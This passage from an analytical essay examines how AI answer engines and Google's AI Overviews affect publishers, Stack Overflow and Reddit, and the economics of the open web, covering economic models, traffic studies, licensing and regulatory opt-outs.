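By the third round, the service is worth less than the forum would be if everyone used it. Nobody goes back to the forum, because a person who returned alone would find nobody there to answer. The company has no reason to retrain the service, since it already has every user and retraining costs money.

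The result depends on how strictly people choose the better option. In the original example, the better option attracts more users but never all of them, so the company loses customers as its service goes stale. It then earns the most by retraining in seven of the 20 rounds, and users end up better off than with the forum alone. If it never retrained, they would end up with about 12 instead of 20. So the model shows that a profitable service can harm its users, but not that this is likely.

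Some of the other assumptions fit the present market poorly. The model has only one service, but a real competitor could win users by training more often. Companies release new language models every few months, and these look up pages between releases. The forum in the model cannot sell anything, whereas Stack Overflow, a large question-and-answer site for programmers, made a deal with OpenAI in 2024. The most realistic assumption is that a forum needs many users. If people stop asking questions in public, looking up pages does not help, because nobody has written the answers.

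### The open web as a fishery

Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, brings in the publishers' money. The model treats the open web like a fishing ground, which renews itself, which anyone can take from, and whose upkeep nobody pays for. The extraction rate e is the share of a page's value that an answer engine keeps instead of returning it as visits. A publisher whose quality is θ, on a scale from 0 to 1, compares two incomes:

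- r(1 − e)θ if it lets the engine read its pages
- ωθ − κ if it blocks the engine

Here r is what full search traffic would pay, ω is what the publisher could earn elsewhere, such as from subscriptions, and κ is the fixed cost of going without the engine. With Peyronnet's illustrative values of r = 1, ω = 0.6 and κ = 0.3, the best publisher would net 0.3 elsewhere (0.6 − 0.3), so it leaves once e passes 0.7. A publisher with a quality of 0.4 would lose money elsewhere (0.24 − 0.3), so it never leaves. The best publishers therefore leave first, while content farms stay.

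Publishers who stay earn less, so they produce less. They also turn to content that an answer cannot easily replace, such as live data, but this content loses its value quickly. In the example, once e passes about 0.74, old pages lose value faster than new pages add it, and the open web shrinks towards nothing.

Competition makes this worse. A single engine that planned for the long run would choose a rate of 0.54, because it would bear all the damage to its source. Two engines would settle at 0.62, five at 0.69 and fifty at 0.72, because each gains from taking a little more while all of them share the damage. Users have the same problem, since each prefers a direct answer to today's question, although a lower rate would serve them better over the years.

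Peyronnet chose these values to make every effect visible, so they can't be used to estimate the real threshold. Total collapse is possible in the model partly because it assumes that search visits fund all new pages, which leaves out people who write for free or to sell products. The economist Joshua Gans, whom Peyronnet cites, has a more hopeful model in which AI takes over the easy questions and learns from what users contribute, and overall quality can rise.

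### What happened to question-and-answer sites

Programming questions provide the earliest real test, because chatbots were good at them early and the main site for them, Stack Overflow, keeps public records. Its users write for free, and their work has been valuable to AI companies. According to *Good Question!* (2026), the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow supplied about 3.4 times as much text as Wikipedia to The Pile, a widely used collection of training data.

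*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) warned that people who asked chatbots would stop contributing to sites like Stack Overflow. In July 2026 Stack Overflow received 1,442 new questions, 99.3% fewer than at its peak in March 2014, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*. But the peak came more than eight years before ChatGPT, so the chatbot can't have caused the whole decline. Poleg makes this point in *Questions Humans Still Ask* with a chart of the monthly totals.

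Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, think that such older trends have misled researchers. Published estimates of ChatGPT's early effect on Stack Overflow include falls of 14% and 25%, and one study of advice communities on Reddit found a fall of 8%. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 Reddit communities where people ask for facts or advice, such as legal advice and tech support, with 90 hobby communities, such as knitting, where a chatbot has less to offer. From the winter and spring before ChatGPT's release to the same six months a year later, posts in the advice communities rose 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. The results rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%.

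They then repeated the analysis for 66 earlier dates, before ChatGPT existed, and found apparent effects as large as the published ones. Communities for idle curiosity, for instance, lost 18% of their posts after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been shrinking at about that rate. The researchers also ran detectors on the posts and found that any increase in generated text was too small to hide a fall as large as the one reported earlier for Reddit.

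This is a good reason to distrust the early estimates, but the main comparison covers only ChatGPT's first six months, and Stack Overflow lost far more questions later. It received 17,938 in December 2024 and 3,314 a year later, an 82% fall that slow drift is unlikely to explain. People also go to Reddit for more than information. Someone facing eviction may want to hear from others who have been through it, while a programmer with a broken loop wants a fix.

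Easy questions were the first to decline on Stack Overflow. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study of 9.3 million questions in which those on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's release, while those that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) sorted a sample of questions from 2020 to 2025 by difficulty in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, and advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%.

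Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists, but the share of advanced questions can grow while their number falls sharply. Stack Overflow received about 75,000 questions a month around the time of ChatGPT's release. If 15% were advanced, that was about 11,000 a month. At 54%, the 3,314 questions asked in December 2025 included about 1,800 advanced ones. On these rough figures, the monthly number of advanced questions fell by more than four-fifths.

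Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, followed users for a year before and a year after ChatGPT's release. People who had mostly answered questions posted fewer answers. Those who had mostly asked questions asked less and answered more, but their answers came to resemble ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them.

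The supply of new pages about programming shrank, yet answers to questions about it got much better over the same years. A model can read a new program's documentation and source code, then run its own solution to see whether it works. Few other subjects allow this. Running code can't show what a town council decided or whether a hair dryer kills dandelions. Research that Peyronnet cites found that models lose little general knowledge when publishers block crawlers, but get worse in specialized fields if the major publishers in those fields do so.

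### Newspapers that blocked the crawlers

Newspapers depend on pages that require original reporting. Many responded to chatbots by adding lines to robots.txt, a file that specifies what crawlers may read on a website, but crawlers can ignore it.

Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, studied 30 large newspaper sites, about three-quarters of which blocked AI crawlers, mostly from mid-2023 on. They compared each site's weekly visits before and after its block with visits to papers that had not yet blocked crawlers or never did. In the six weeks after a block, visits fell by about 7% in all three of their data sets, but the fall was clearly more than chance in only one. In the data from a panel of real households, which excludes visits by bots, the change could have been anything from a 15% fall to a 2% rise. After about 20 weeks the effect was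 no longer distinguishable from zero, and sites ranked from 101st to 500th showed no loss.

Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the papers that blocked crawlers less, so fewer people thought of visiting them. This explanation does not fit the timing well. In 2023 ChatGPT answered mostly from training data that crawlers had collected long before, so a new block should have changed little within six weeks. They did find that these papers had not been losing more visits than the others before the block, and that 19 of the 24 sites that blocked made no other change to the file. But 24 sites is a small sample, and the safest reading is that blocking brought no visible gain in readers.

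Compared with large shopping sites, the newspapers' pages also gained about 68% more interactive elements, such as buttons and forms, and 50% more advertising technology. The newspapers did not publish more text, and advertisements for editorial jobs held up better than those for other jobs. So newspapers tried to earn more from each visitor before they cut back on reporters. The main analysis stops in May 2024, when Google introduced Overviews, so it doesn't cover the effects of the larger losses since then.

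The earlier years give some support to Google's case. Until May 2024, the newspapers lost mostly direct visits, from people who typed the address or used a bookmark, while visits from search held steady, so they were losing readers for reasons that had little to do with Google. After that, both kinds of visit fell, although Google also changed its ranking that August.

Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*, reports that the owner of the Daily Mail told British regulators that click-through rates had fallen by up to 89%, and that Google search supplied 35.5% of The New York Times's traffic, down from 44% three years earlier. A survey of premium publishers cited by Xu and colleagues found a median fall of 10% in visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025. Google says total clicks are "relatively stable", and Nick Fox, a senior vice president,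 told the BBC that "the web is thriving". Both sides could be right if clicks have moved from newspapers to other sites.

### Paying for pages

Licensing has gone further than any other remedy. OpenAI has a licensing deal with Stack Overflow, and Google has licensed Reddit's content since February 2024. About 400 publishers, including The Washington Post, CNN and the Financial Times, take part in Google's pilot scheme for licensing news to its AI products. The Information and Digiday have reported that Google is testing payments for material used in AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the terms are not public.

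Google could probably afford to replace the advertising income that websites lose. In the experiment that hid Overviews, websites lost about 0.23 clicks for each one shown. At one cent a visit, that is 0.23 cents per Overview. If Overviews appear on 42% of five trillion searches a year, the total comes to about $4.8 billion, or 2% of Google's search revenue. The estimate is crude because it applies American desktop behavior to the whole world and treats visits to shops like visits to newspapers.

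Visits also bring publishers more than advertising revenue. Agarwal and Sen point out that publishers use them to turn casual visitors into subscribers and to learn what readers want, and that a license fee replaces neither benefit. They also expect large publishers to get the deals, because small ones have too little bargaining power, and warn that the publishers who are paid may come to depend on Google.

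Another idea is to charge crawlers for each page they read, which would at least set a price for small sites' pages. But an engine can read a page once and use it in thousands of answers, so the site would have to guess its future use. Peyronnet also notes that a price reflects quality only if the engine can judge what a page is worth and refuses to overpay. Otherwise, the owner of 10,000 pages made for ten cents each would collect the fee too.

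Engines could instead pay each source for what it adds to an answer, using the Shapley value, which averages a source's contribution over every order in which the sources could be added. Suppose an answer about weeds is worth 6 cents with only the university guide, 4 with only the gardening blog and 8 with both. The guide adds 6 cents if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so it gets 5. The blog adds 4 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so it gets 3.

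This seems unfair once other sites copy the guide. If ten other sites publish the same advice in different words, and the answer is worth 6 cents with any one of the eleven, each gets about half a cent, so the university that did the work earns an eleventh of what it would have earned alone. Any such scheme needs a page filter that can distinguish an original from its copies, and language models make copies very easy to produce.

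Peyronnet adds that payment does not remove engines' temptation to take more than their rivals do, and proposes that engines also commit to sending publishers a minimum number of visits. Google has made source links more prominent but has not promised a minimum. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* compares several rules for crediting sources and finds that they trade off the welfare of users against that of publishers.

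### Opt-outs, regulators and courts

A publisher can only bargain over a license if it can refuse the use of its pages. Until 2026, Google gave sites no separate way to keep their pages out of Overviews while staying in its ranked results. The setting that 21 popular publishers used to block Gemini did not apply to Overviews.

On June 3, 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI search features and out of the fine-tuning of its models, and to credit the pages it uses with clear links. Google has until early March 2027 to comply and must report on its progress every six months during the first year. The British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction* adds that Google must also give publishers data on how people engage with their material in these features. Later in June the CMA also required Google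 to rank results fairly, including in Overviews.

Google started testing the AI search opt-out with some British sites and said it would extend it worldwide, as Stan (2026) reported in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*. Google also said that opting out would not affect a site's rank in ordinary results, according to Mediaweek's *UK publishers win Google AI search opt-out*.

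A publisher gains little by opting out alone. If one of ten good pages on clearing a lawn of weeds opts out, Google can write the Overview from the other nine. The Overview will still appear above the ranked results and take the clicks, and the tenth page will no longer be linked in it. If all ten opted out, Google would have nothing good to summarize, and the pages might get their visitors back. Publishers therefore gain from opting out together. Peyronnet suggests that they bargain as a group, as European press publishers can under a 2019 copyright directive. A newspaper with an exclusive story is in a stronger position, at least until other sites rewrite it.

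If the best publishers jointly withheld their work, answers would probably get worse, which Agarwal and Sen count as a harm to users. The CMA has said it may act further to secure "a fair exchange of value" between Google and publishers, which could mean payment, but it has not yet ordered any.

The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in 2025 into Google's use of publishers' pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and of YouTube creators' videos for training, according to the Chinese trade site CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026). Officials objected to the way Google let publishers refuse the use of their pages. CBINEWS thinks the AI Overviews opt-out that a UK regulator ordered Google to offer may help the company answer that objection.

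Publishers in the United States have mostly lost in court so far. Judge Amit Mehta, who also decided the government's antitrust case against Google, dismissed the antitrust claims of the homework service Chegg and the magazine publisher Penske Media. He also rejected a proposed class action by Arkansas newspapers, as Abu-Fadel reports. Under copyright law, the question is instead whether a copy replaces the original in the market. Agarwal and Sen think their experiment may be relevant to that question because it measured people reading an answer instead of visiting its sources, but they do not argue that it proves infringement.

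### Pages that could do without search visits

Not every page depends on visits from search. What would be left without them depends on who pays for each kind of page.

| Kind of page | Who pays for it | What it loses if answers replace visits |
|---|---|---|
| Makers' and shops' own pages | Buyers of the product | Little, if the answer names the product |
| Government and university pages | Mostly taxpayers and students | Readers, but not income |
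| Wikipedia, forums, hobby blogs | Donors and unpaid writers | Recognition and new contributors |
| Large newspapers | Subscribers and advertisers | Some advertising and future subscribers |
| Independent reviews, local news, how-to sites | Advertisers and sales commissions | Much of their income |
| Mass-generated pages | Advertisers | Income, but ten visits still cover the cost |

Unpaid writing also depends on people visiting the page. Wikipedia earns nothing from a visit, but some visitors become editors. Contributors also respond to small signs that somebody values their work. *Good Question!* reports an experiment in which people who received an anonymous upvote on Stack Overflow went on to contribute more, and also answered more of other people's questions. Writers get no upvotes from readers who see their advice only in a chatbot's answer.

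Losing visits also harms expensive pages more than cheap ones. If each visit earns one cent, an article that cost $100 to produce makes a $50 profit from 15,000 visits. If it loses 40% of those visits, it earns only $90, which is less than it cost. A page that cost ten cents still earns $6 after dropping from 1,000 visits to 600. Answers that take clicks from every site could therefore put careful publishers out of business while sites that publish generated pages survive.

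The loss would matter most for questions where people need an independent opinion. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots rely heavily on independent media and review sites for questions about electronics, and most such sites depend on advertising and commissions for income. If they closed, an answer about mattresses would have to rely on the makers' pages, forum posts and generated reviews, and it could pass every claim check by reporting those sources accurately.

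A ranked list would suffer from the same shortage, since it can only link to existing pages. But each click on a list helps to pay for a page without a contract between the search engine and the site, whereas someone has to arrange payment for the pages behind an answer. Lists also work better with public conversation. When people ask on a forum how to kill dandelions and others reply, the exchange becomes a page that anyone can find. If someone tells a chatbot that boiling water worked, the company may be able to train its next model on that, but Kim and colleagues point out that private exchanges with AI leave nothing in a searchable archive.
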